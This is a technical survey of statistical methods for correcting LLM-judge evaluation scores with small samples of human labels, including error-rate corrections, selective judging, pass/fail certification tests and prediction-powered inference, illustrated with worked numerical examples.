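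| Evaluation | Human check | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 tasks, after excluding 12 | 65.7% | 59% to 72% at the widest |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, best judge | 576 pairs of answers | 76.4% | 73% to 80% |
| *AgentAbstain* | 200 responses | 98.0% | 95% to 99% |

*AgentAbstain* comes closest to justifying the raw score, because the error in the score can't exceed the share of disagreements, which is small. But in all four disagreements, the judge recorded an abstention where most of the annotators did not. The measured abstention rate is therefore two points too high on this sample, and mistakes of this kind could plausibly affect 0.8% to 5% of responses. A second round of 80 responses had two disagreements, one in each direction.

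The GDPval grader agreed with experts five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another (70.8%). The agreement formula gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other doesn't, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which an overall figure doesn't show. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and do not treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

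The medical evaluation shows most clearly that judges with similar agreement with people can give very different results. Three judges had kappas of 0.52 to 0.58 against the same clinicians. Each then compared the same answers to 516 questions from EuroLLM-9B and a fine-tuned version of it. Counting ties as half, they gave the fine-tuned version win rates of 34%, 51% and 71%, each with an interval of about four points either way. The highest and lowest rates are 37 points apart, so at least one judge is off by at least 18 points, whatever win rate clinicians would have given.

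One reason is that the check hardly covered the newly trained models, whose answers appeared in only 3 of the 1,325 pairs that two or more clinicians had reviewed. The 576 validation pairs were also the easy ones, on which all the clinicians agreed. Over all 1,325 pairs, the best judge matched the other clinicians' most common verdict 62% of the time. That is higher than the 58% for individual clinicians but well below the judge's 77% on the easy pairs.

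Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found similar shifts on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. On 29,511 physician-labelled judgments, their grader, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672 on an accuracy measure that weights both verdicts equally). But it scored one model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published result with the original grader, GPT-4.1. Its score was 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on another subset. The two graders scored different answers from the model, but the researchers argue that this can't explain the gap, because OpenAI's own scores were lower even when the model reasoned for longer. They conclude that no single constant could correct for the difference between graders, and they compare models only under one grader.

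A looser definition of agreement can hide a consistent difference between the judge's scores and people's. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to computer break-ins, judges' scores were within one point of a security expert's for 98% of the checkpoints compared. A judge that marked every answer one point too low would reach 100% on that measure. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, and the average difference would have been more useful to report.

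### Letting the judge decline

An evaluation can leave outputs unscored when the judge's confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) developed this approach, called selective judging, for pairwise comparisons. The judge reports a confidence with each verdict, and the evaluator accepts only verdicts above a threshold. The method sets this threshold using a small sample of human-labelled comparisons. Starting at the strictest threshold, it counts how often accepted verdicts contradict the human labels and computes an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as that limit stays below the target. Comparisons that fall below a cheap judge's threshold go to a stronger judge, and those that fall below the strongest judge's threshold are left unscored.

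The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that people will agree with at least a stated share of the verdicts it accepts. On summaries of online posts with a target of 90% agreement, it met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it accepted only 55.7% of comparisons. With a target of 95%, it accepted 28.9%.

Later work, such as *SCOPE* (2026), also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) keeps this kind of guarantee and accepts more verdicts by evaluating uncertain cases a second way before declining to judge them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) cautions that its guarantees do not certify that a verdict is correct.

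This guarantee is useful when each verdict is used individually, for example to filter training data. It doesn't provide an interval for an average score, because it excludes the comparisons the judge declines, which are probably the harder ones, and because it limits how many accepted verdicts are wrong but not which model the errors favor. Suppose the judge accepts 55.7% of comparisons, prefers model A in 75% of those, and agrees with people on exactly 90% of them. People might prefer A in anywhere from 65% to 85% of the accepted comparisons and in anywhere from none to all of the declined ones, so A's overall win rate could be anywhere from 36% to 92%. Having people label a random sample of the declined comparisons would narrow this range considerably, but the team would still have to estimate which model the judge's errors favor in the comparisons it accepted.

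## Correcting the score with the judge's error rates

If a team knows how often a judge errs in each direction, it can calculate the true rate from the raw score. The arithmetic is simple, but the resulting interval is often wider than the one from the human labels alone.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate turns the formula for the expected raw score into

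expected raw score = (1 − specificity) + true rate × J

where J is Youden's J. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, with the sensitivity and specificity found in the labelled sample. In the running example these are 108/120 = 90% and 56/80 = 70%, which makes J 0.6, and the raw score is 68%:

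(0.68 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 63.3%

The formula needs a J above zero. At zero, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its score contains no information about the true rate. The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If this judge had passed only 28% of the judge-only set, the formula would give −3.3%, which Lee and colleagues would raise to 0%. A clearly negative result is worth investigating because it suggests that the estimated specificity is too low or that the judge's error rates differ between the two sets.

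The corrected estimate has a small bias because it divides by J, which is itself uncertain, but in practice the correction's main weakness is its variance. In the running example the bias is about 0.1 points, compared with almost five for the raw score. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed for the corrected score to be less biased than the raw one. About five are enough for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, but a judge at 55%, barely better than chance, needs about 110.

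### The interval in the running example

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each adds a term to the variance. With θ for the corrected score, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled outputs that people passed and failed,

variance = ( raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − θ)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ + θ² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁ ) / J²

The specificity term has weight (1 − θ)² because an error in the estimated specificity affects only the bad outputs, which are a fraction 1 − θ of the total. The sensitivity term likewise has weight θ², since sensitivity applies only to the good outputs.

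| Source of uncertainty | Term before dividing by J² | Standard error it would cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 1,800 outputs | 0.000121 | 1.8 points |
| Specificity, from 80 bad outputs | 0.000353 | 3.1 points |
| Sensitivity, from 120 good outputs | 0.000301 | 2.9 points |
| All three | 0.000775 | 4.6 points |

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 54.2% to 72.4%. This simple interval is unreliable when the judge makes no mistakes on one class of labelled outputs, because the term for that class in the standard error becomes zero. The usual interval for sensitivity or specificity alone has the same problem.

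Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel proposed in 2014. It takes four steps:

1. Add one correct and one wrong verdict to each class of labelled outputs. Specificity becomes 57/82 = 69.5% and sensitivity 109/122 = 89.3%.
2. Add 1.92 passes and 1.92 fails to the judge-only set (half of 1.96² each). With 1,800 outputs the raw score hardly moves.
3. Recompute the corrected score and its standard error from these figures, using the enlarged counts. They come to 63.7% and 4.7 points.
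4. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × ( θ × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁ − (1 − θ) × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ ), here −0.3 points.

The result is 63.3% with an interval from 54% to 73%. Any part of an interval below 0% or above 100% is cut off.

The 200 human labels alone give 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%. Adding 1,800 judge verdicts widens the interval by about five points.

Part of the reason is the division by J, which multiplies every error in the inputs by 1/0.6. The correction also uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence about the true rate, which is that people passed 120 of the 200 outputs. Scoring more outputs with the judge doesn't help much. With an unlimited judge-only set, the first row of the table would disappear, but the simple interval would still be ±8.4 points, against ±6.8 for the human labels alone.

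An advantage of ignoring the sample's own pass rate is that the correction still works if the sample is unusual only in that rate, as in the example of user complaints.

### Tests of the corrected interval

In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the conventional interval almost never contained the true rate, but the adjusted interval contained it close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates tested. Each run used 1,000 outputs scored by the judge and 200 labelled outputs. The result held for three other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and with 500 labelled outputs.

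The simulation is an easy test for two reasons. The simulated judge has the same error rates in both sets by construction, and each labelled sample contains exactly 100 good and 100 bad outputs, whatever the true rate. At a true rate of 95%, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten bad outputs, so the specificity estimate would be far less reliable.

The same researchers also tested the method on real judge errors. They treated Chatbot Arena's human votes on six older models as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers. They then split the pairs at random 100 times, each time using 10% as the labelled sample and 90% as the judge-only set.

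| Model | Win rate according to people | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 97% | 21 points |
| Claude-v1 | 79% | 95% | 26 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 62% | 99% | 18 points |
| Alpaca-13B | 36% | 96% | 19 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30% | 97% | 26 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 21% | 99% | 27 points |

The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, including when GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the judges. Coverage was at or above the target, although with 100 splits each figure is uncertain by about four points. Coverage is probably also slightly overstated, because the "true" win rate comes from the same pool of votes as the judge-only set. That set contains 90% of the pool, so the raw score varies less between splits than it would between fresh samples.

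The intervals are honest but wide. A typical one for Claude-v1 would run from about 66% to 92%, which includes GPT-4's win rate.

For ratings, the correction estimates the distribution of human grades by inverting a table of error rates, one for each combination of human and judge grade. In the simulated conference, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to about 312, and the corrected count averaged about 265 over ten runs. But six grades require many more error rates than pass/fail verdicts do, and 200 labels are too few to estimate them precisely. The published standard errors imply that the corrected count varied by about 37 papers from run to run, against 8 for the raw count. For "weak reject", the raw count was only 22 papers too high on average, so correcting a single run would usually have made the count less accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely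 used grades, or assuming that the judge is seldom wrong by more than a grade or two.

### When the correction beats human labels alone

A team with money for m labels can use them to correct a judge or can simply report the share that people passed. Suppose the judge-only set is so large that its own sampling error is negligible. Lee and colleagues show that, with a reasonably large labelled sample, the corrected score has the smaller variance when

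θ × (1 − θ) > ( (1 − θ) × spec × (1 − spec) + θ × sens × (1 − sens) ) / J²

The left side is the variance each human label contributes on its own, and the right side is the variance per label of the corrected score. The condition is equivalent to a squared correlation between judge and human labels above one half.

This is a demanding standard. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85.4% on both, and at 85.4% the correction matches the precision of the human pass rate only when the true rate is 50%. At 90% on both, the correction is more precise than the human pass rate for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95% for true rates between 6% and 94%. The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of about 0.39, so a team using it would need about 1.6 times as many labels to match the precision of the human pass rate, no matter how many outputs the judge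 scored.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash) on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B. None met the condition at any true win rate, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. People disagree a good deal about which chatbot answer is better, which limits how well any judge can predict a single vote. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when judging GPT-4's answers. The correction would therefore beat human labels for some range of win rates, but a team would still have to check that the actual win rate lies in that range.

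Current judges can do better on tasks with clearer answers. Sun and colleagues measured the error rates of four judges of computer-use agents. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, has a squared correlation of about 0.63 at the agents' true success rate of 43%. A corrected score from this judge would need only about 58% as many labels as a human-only estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches about 0.47 and GPT-4o about 0.44, so both fall short.

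A judge that fails the condition can still be useful, because failing rules out only this use of the labels. Methods that also use the sample's own pass rate can benefit from weaker judges.

### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, for example before releasing the model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same formula into a test for this decision.

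The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit, and the test certifies the model only if the data make this hypothesis implausible. The test can err by certifying a model that fails too often, which the team will accept at most 5% of the time, or by failing to certify a model that is good enough.

Because the question is about failures, it is easier to count the outputs that the judge flags as bad. Its catch rate is the share of true failures that it flags (the specificity), and its false-flag rate is the share of good outputs that it flags (1 − sensitivity). A model exactly at the limit would have an expected flag rate of

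shifted limit = limit × catch rate + (1 − limit) × false-flag rate

The test certifies the model if the judge's flag rate on the judge-only set is below the shifted limit by at least 1.645 standard errors, the usual margin for a one-sided test at 5%. The squared standard error is

shifted limit × (1 − shifted limit) / n + limit² × catch × (1 − catch) / failures + (1 − limit)² × false-flag × (1 − false-flag) / good outputs

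where the last two counts refer to the labelled sample.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the judge scores 10,000 outputs. People label another 200 and fail 20 of them. The judge catches 16 of those 20 failures and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 good outputs, so its catch rate is 80% and its false-flag rate is 5%. The shifted limit, which is the share of outputs the judge would flag if exactly 10% were failures, is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%.

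| Source of uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|
| Flag rate, from 10,000 outputs | 0.000011 |
| Catch rate, from 20 failures | 0.000080 |
| False-flag rate, from 180 good outputs | 0.000214 |
| Total | 0.000305 |

The standard error is 1.75 points, so the judge has to flag fewer than 12.5 − 1.645 × 1.75 ≈ 9.6% of outputs. Corrected for the judge's error rates, that flag rate gives an estimated failure rate of (9.6 − 5) / 0.75 ≈ 6.2%.

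A test on human labels alone is less strict. The model passes if its observed failure rate is below 10% − 1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 6.5%, which means at most 13 failures in 200. By the normal approximation, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test about 84% of the time and the judge-based test about 62% of the time, so the 10,000 judge verdicts have brought no gain.

More than two thirds of the variance comes from the false-flag rate, even with 180 good outputs to estimate it from. When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are good, so a small error in the false-flag rate affects almost everything the judge scores. An error of one percentage point in that rate moves the estimated failure rate by more than one point.

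The judge-based test also ignores how often people marked the model's outputs as failures. They marked 20 of the 200 labelled outputs that way, too many for the model to pass the human-only test, but the judge-based test would still certify the model if the judge flagged 9.5% of the judge-only set.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test has the better chance of certifying a good model. For a model just below the limit, the condition is the same as for estimates, a squared correlation above one half. It is harder to meet for better models because the labelled sample contains fewer failures, which makes the catch rate less certain. In the example above, a judge that caught 95% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs would meet the condition at a true failure rate of 5%.

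#### What the 5% guarantee rests on

Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certifications as a finite-sample guarantee, but they prove only that the risk is at most 5% plus an error term. This term shrinks as the square roots of three counts grow: the judge-only outputs, the labelled failures and the labelled good outputs. They don't calculate its size for a given sample. The proof treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a handful of failures, and they say the guarantee may lose precision when labelled samples are very small or failures are rare. The number of labelled failures is usually the smallest of the three counts, and it was 20 in the example.

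The guarantee also holds only if both sets are random samples from the same population, the judge's errors on different outputs are independent, and nobody used the labelled sample to choose the judge.

An example from the paper's appendix shows how one unlucky sample can lead to a wrong certification. The test was applied to a small model that classifies tweets as hateful or not. The model's true error rate was 41% and the limit was 30%, so it should have failed. In a labelled sample of 25 tweets, the judge caught all eight of the model's errors but wrongly flagged 9 of its 17 correct answers. This put the false-flag rate at 53% and the shifted limit at 67%. The judge flagged only 45% of the large set, so the test certified the model. The corrected estimate would have shown that something was wrong, because the formula gives an impossible failure rate of about −17%. A judge that wrongly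 flags 53% of correct answers can flag 45% overall only if it catches fewer than 45% of errors, but in the sample it caught all of them.

#### Experiments and the cost of not knowing the error rates

Feng and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times per setting on simulated data and on three real datasets. Two of these, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain toxic comments that small language models had to classify. The third, SafeRLHF, contains answers from the model Alpaca-7B with human safety labels. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

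The false certification rate stayed at about 5% for all the tests compared. The judge-based test certified good models more often than the human-only test when the judge was accurate, and less often when the judge was inaccurate. On Jigsaw, combining several judge prompts gave a higher catch rate and fewer false flags than either of two single prompts, which led to fewer missed certifications. Tests based on the difference correction usually did better than the judge-based test, especially with poor judges.

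None of these tests came close to the performance of an idealised version that uses the judge's exact error rates. In the example with the 10% limit, only the first row of the variance table would apply to that version. It would certify the model at any flag rate below 12.0%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 9.3%, whereas the real test requires an estimated rate below 6.2%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and prove that more judge scores cannot close it. As the judge-only set grows, the idealised test's probability of passing any model whose true failure rate is below the limit approaches 100%, but the size of the labelled sample still limits the real test.

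### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Outside knowledge about the judge can help narrow the gap. For example, a team that has used the same judge on similar tasks may be confident that it catches at least 80% of failures. Feng and colleagues replaced any estimated error rate outside such bounds with the nearest bound, which reduced missed certifications, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But the tightest bounds in their experiments lay within 1% to 5% of the judge's actual error rates, which a real team would not know. If the true error rate lies outside the bounds, the risk of a false certification can rise above 5%.

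A related method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed counts most probable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write the logarithm of this probability as a sum over the four kinds of labelled output and the two kinds of judge-only output. With the counts from the running example, and r = θ × sens + (1 − θ) × (1 − spec) for the expected raw score, it is

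108 log(θ × sens) + 12 log(θ × (1 − sens)) + 24 log((1 − θ) × (1 − spec)) + 56 log((1 − θ) × spec) + 1,224 log(r) + 576 log(1 − r)

The first four terms contain θ directly, so this method does use the pass rate in the labelled sample. The maximum is at a true rate of 61.2%, a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 68.3%. The true rate lies between the 60% from people and the 63.3% from the error-rate correction. In large samples its variance is

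θ × (1 − θ) / m × ( 1 − n / (n + m) × squared correlation )

which gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from about 56% to 67%. This is narrower than the interval from human labels alone, with the same judge and the same data that produced 54% to 73% above. The tuned difference correction has the same precision in large samples.

Shen and colleagues then restrict the sensitivity and specificity to bounds, a method they call constrained maximum likelihood. Fixing both at single values shows the trade-off most clearly. With the correct values, the standard error in the running example would fall from 2.8 to 1.6 points. But if a team fixes the specificity at 75% when it is really 70%, the formulas from Shen and colleagues give a bias of about 2.4 points in the estimated true rate. The typical error, including this bias, is then 2.9 points, which is no better than before. Collecting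 more data would reduce the sampling error but not the bias, so wrong values are most harmful in large evaluations. When failures are rare, a wrong value for the false-flag rate matters most.

Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the labelled sample instead of guessing them. For each error rate they compute a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the labels and no earlier knowledge. The bounds tighten as labels accumulate. In the running example they are about 86% to 92% for sensitivity and 64% to 75% for specificity. The unconstrained solution already lies inside both, so the bounds don't change it. They matter when the judge's pass rates in the two sets differ by more than usual. Unconstrained maximum likelihood can fit part of such a difference by moving the judge's error rates, and the bounds limit how far they can move.

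On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs as one group, including the tuned difference correction. Adding about 10% more human labels would have a similar effect. Sorting outputs into three groups by the judge's stated confidence and estimating separate error rates for each reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and just over 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains where labels were scarce. This fits the idea that a judge makes different mistakes on easy and hard outputs, which a single sensitivity and specificity can't describe.

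The version that takes its bounds from the labelled sample has weaker theoretical support than its results might suggest. The proofs cover only fixed values, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not cover using the same labels for both the bounds and the estimate. These bounds also add no new information about the judge, unlike bounds from earlier work with it. The experiments measured bias, variance and mean squared error but not coverage, so there is no evidence yet that a 95% confidence interval built around this estimate would contain the true rate 95% of the time.

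## Correcting the score with the average difference between people and judge

A team can correct a judge's average score using only the net effect of the judge's errors, which the team can measure directly on the labelled sample. It doesn't need to know how often the judge errs in each direction. In the running example, people pass 60% of the 200 labelled outputs and the judge passes 66%, so the judge's score on that sample is six points too high. Subtracting six points from the judge's 68% pass rate on the other 1,800 outputs gives a corrected pass rate of 62%.

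Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its current name, usually shortened to PPI. They had scientists in mind who hold a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. A judge's verdict is a prediction of a human label, so the method carries over unchanged:

corrected score = raw judge score + average of (human label − judge score) over the labelled sample

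### Why it works with any judge

Suppose the judge would pass a share r of all outputs of the kind being evaluated, and people would pass a share θ. Over many random samples, the raw judge score averages r and the human-minus-judge difference averages θ − r. The corrected score is the sum of the two, so it averages θ whatever the value of r. Even a judge that simply passed every answer longer than 100 words would give an unbiased corrected score, though probably an imprecise one. The error-rate correction is undefined when Youden's J is zero, because it divides by J.

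Song, Kluger and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that the method needs a random labelled sample that nobody used to tune the judge, and a judge score for every output. A team can easily break the second condition by accident if it drops long transcripts on which the judge timed out, and the result then describes only the shorter ones. The correction works with any scoring rule, so the team can keep those transcripts and score each timeout as a fail, in both the labelled and unlabelled outputs.

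The judge's quality does affect the width of the interval. The raw score and the average difference come from separate outputs, so their variances add:

variance = variance of judge scores / n + variance of the differences / m

With pass/fail labels, the difference is −1 for a wrong pass, +1 for a wrong fail and 0 otherwise. The judge and people disagree on 36 of the 200 labelled outputs, and the average difference is −0.06, so the variance of the differences is 0.18 − 0.06² ≈ 0.176. That gives

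0.218 / 1,800 + 0.176 / 200 ≈ 0.0010

or a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from 55.8% to 68.2%. The human labels alone give 53.2% to 66.8%. The correction helps because the differences vary less than the human labels themselves, whose variance is 0.24.

A judge's errors widen the interval when they vary from one output to the next. If the judge rated every output exactly half a grade too high, all the differences would be equal, so their variance would be zero and the error would add nothing to the interval's width. If the judge scored by coin toss, the variance of the differences would rise to 0.49 and the interval would widen to ±10 points, compared with ±6.8 for the human labels alone.

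### Older versions of the idea

Survey statisticians worked on the same problem long before language models. For example, a statistics office may have tax records for every firm but only enough money to interview a few hundred. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to the "difference estimator" that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, which the original PPI paper also acknowledges. Mozer credits the newer work with extending the approach beyond averages and providing accessible software, but argues that its central guarantee, validity with any prediction model, is old.

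The survey literature also separates two questions that a team might be asking. The usual PPI interval treats the outputs as draws from a larger population, such as all replies the model could give. A survey statistician typically asks about a fixed list. If the team only wants to know what share of these particular 2,000 outputs people would pass, it already has the answer for 200 of them, and it knows the judge's average over the whole list exactly. The variance is then

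(1 − 200/2,000) × 0.176 / 200 ≈ 0.0008

which gives ±5.5 points instead of ±6.2. That narrower interval suits a claim about March's replies but not one about April's.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to evaluating generated text. They used control variates, a technique from simulation that reduces the noise in one average by subtracting a related quantity whose average is known. Their automatic scores came from metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference. On summaries and question answering, the method cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was 0.31, which gives a squared correlation of about 0.1.

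Besides better metrics, Chaganty and colleagues needed less noisy human ratings. When annotators rated the overall quality of summaries, disagreement between annotators added as much variance as real differences between the summaries did. By their formula, even a metric that perfectly predicted the average person's rating could at most halve the number of labels needed. Asking annotators to edit each summary, and measuring how much they changed, cut this relative noise to about a third but raised the price per summary from $0.15 to $0.40. The same limit applies to a language-model judge, because noise in individual labels lowers its squared correlation with those labels even if it always matches the consensus.

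### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

Rearranging the difference correction shows where it can go wrong:

corrected score = human pass rate + (judge's pass rate in the judge-only set − judge's pass rate in the labelled sample)

People pass 60% of the labelled sample. The judge's pass rate is two points higher on the judge-only set than on the labelled sample, which suggests that the labelled outputs are, by chance, slightly worse than usual. The difference correction adds the full two points to the human pass rate. But people pass only 82% of the labelled outputs that the judge passes (108 of 132), and they pass 18% of those it fails (12 of 68). Because these rates differ by 64 points, a two-point rise in the judge's pass rate goes with a rise of only about 1.3 points in the human pass rate.

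Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the term in brackets by a weight w. The bracket averages zero over random samples, so the corrected score is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, a property that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also relies on. The weight changes only the variance:

variance = V(human) / m + w² × V(judge) × (1/m + 1/n) − 2w × Cov / m

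V stands for the variance of a single label or score, and Cov for the covariance between the human label and the judge score. The middle term is the noise that the judge adds, and the last term is the noise that it removes. Plotted against w, the variance is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at

w = n / (n + m) × Cov / V(judge)

In the running example, the covariance is 108/200 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144 and the judge's variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. Their ratio is 0.64, the same gap of 64 points as above. Multiplying by 1,800/2,000 gives a weight of 0.58 and a corrected score of 60% + 0.58 × 2 ≈ 61.2%. Putting the best weight back into the variance formula leaves the same large-sample variance as maximum likelihood:

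variance = V(human) / m × ( 1 − n / (n + m) × squared correlation )

With a squared correlation of 0.385, the variance is 0.24/200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.385) ≈ 0.00078. The standard error is 2.8 points, and the confidence interval runs from 55.7% to 66.6%. Without a judge, a team would need 200 / 0.653 ≈ 306 human labels for the same precision.

The error-rate correction belongs to the same family. If a team applies it to the judge's pass rate in the labelled sample, it returns exactly the human pass rate there. For the judge-only set, it therefore adds the two-point gap divided by J, which makes 60% + 2/0.6 = 63.3%. The corrections differ only in how much weight they give the gap:

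| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60.0% | 53.2% to 66.8% | 200 |
| Tuned difference correction | 0.58 | 61.2% | 55.7% to 66.6% | 306 |
| Difference correction, judge averaged over all 2,000 | 0.90 | 61.8% | 55.9% to 67.7% | 263 |
| Difference correction | 1 | 62.0% | 55.8% to 68.2% | 239 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.67 | 63.3% | 54.2% to 72.4% | 111 |

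For pass/fail verdicts from a judge that beats chance, the best weight lies between 0 and 1. The plain difference correction uses a weight of 1, while the error-rate correction uses 1/J, which exceeds 1 for every imperfect judge. The error-rate correction is therefore always further from the best weight and has a larger variance. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the difference correction has the smaller variance unless the judge is perfect.

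Because the curve is symmetric around its lowest point, the plain difference correction (a weight of 1) is better than ignoring the judge (a weight of 0) only if the best weight is above one half. In the running example, it is only just above. The tuned version avoids this risk in large samples because it can reduce the weight to almost zero. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic simulated predictions that contained as much noise as signal, where the best weight is about one half. The plain correction was no better than human labelling alone, but the tuned one needed only about half as many labels.

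The third row of the table averages the judge's score over every output, including the labelled ones, as only some versions of PPI do. Song and colleagues consider the difference negligible when the labelled sample is a small part of the total. Here it changes the margin from ±6.2 to ±5.9. With tuning, the choice stops mattering in large samples because the weight adjusts for it.

In practice the team has to estimate the best weight from the same labels it uses for the correction, which reintroduces a small bias. Chaganty and colleagues show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the bias matters mainly when there are very few labels. A team with a separate pilot sample can estimate the weight from that sample and keep the corrected score exactly unbiased.

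### Replacing each verdict with an average human label

Another way to use the labelled sample is to work out what each verdict is worth in human labels. Chen and colleagues derive this method from the efficient influence function, a tool that statisticians use to find the smallest variance an estimator can reach in large samples. The calculation itself is short:

1. Average the human labels separately for each verdict. People pass 81.8% of the outputs that the judge passes and 17.6% of those that it fails.
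2. Give every output the average for its verdict. Over all 2,000 outputs the judge has 1,356 passes and 644 fails.
3. Take the mean, (1,356 × 0.818 + 644 × 0.176) / 2,000 = 61.2%.
4. Add the average difference between the human labels and these new scores in the labelled sample. Here it is zero, because the new scores are averages of those same labels.

The result equals the tuned difference correction because a pass/fail verdict has only two values. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a single weight captures all the information the verdicts contain about human labels.

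Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that with pass/fail labels and verdicts, no asymptotically unbiased estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than the tuned correction. A team that has only pass/fail verdicts and a random labelled sample therefore can't gain much from a different formula. It needs more labels, a better judge or more information about each output. To use that extra information, Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the human labels for each combination of verdict and output features. For example, if a judge is reliable on short answers but erratic on long ones, a "pass" on a short answer should count for more.

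### Ratings and continuous scores

With three or more possible scores, the average human label may not rise in a straight line. Suppose that a judge rates outputs from 1 to 5 while people pass or fail them, and that 40 of the 200 labelled outputs get each rating:

| Judge's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that people pass | 5% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 90% |

People pass 32% overall. If the judge gives each rating equally often in another 1,800 outputs, the methods have these margins of error:

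| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| Difference correction with ratings from 1 to 5 | ±17.7 points |
| Difference correction with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned difference correction | ±5.3 points |
| Average human label for each rating | ±5.0 points |

The plain difference correction does badly with the original ratings because it subtracts a number between 1 and 5 from a label that is 0 or 1. It is still unbiased, but the differences vary widely. Tuning fixes the scale automatically. Averaging the labels for each rating also captures the sharp rise in the average label between ratings 3 and 5, and makes the 200 labels worth about 338 instead of 299.

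Chen and colleagues simulated a much stronger curve. Outputs fell into three groups, which the judge always identified correctly and scored 1, 2 and 3. The groups' true average quality was 1, 2 and a third value, which the researchers raised from 3 to 9. At 3, the judge's scores matched the true averages and all the corrections had equally wide intervals. As the third value rose, all the corrections kept roughly correct coverage, but the plain difference correction became the least precise and the methods that could follow the curve became the most precise. With the third value at 9 and a very large judge-only set, the variance per human label in this design works out to 13.7 for human labels alone, 9 for the plain correction, 3 for the tuned one and 1 for separate averages.

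This is consistent with Chaganty and colleagues' proof that no unbiased estimator beats their control variate, which is essentially the tuned correction. Their proof concerns the worst case among all distributions with the same variances and correlation. If the relationship between human and judge scores is curved, an estimator that learns the curve can do better on that data.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, use a flexible machine-learning model to estimate the relationship between judge score and human label. They show that the result always improves on human labels alone, and that it has the smallest large-sample variance of any PPI estimator if the model converges on the true relationship. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend simpler methods. One fits a straight line from judge score to human label,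 which they prove is equivalent to the tuned correction in large samples. Another, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall. In large samples, it is at least as precise as any other rising transformation of the judge's score.

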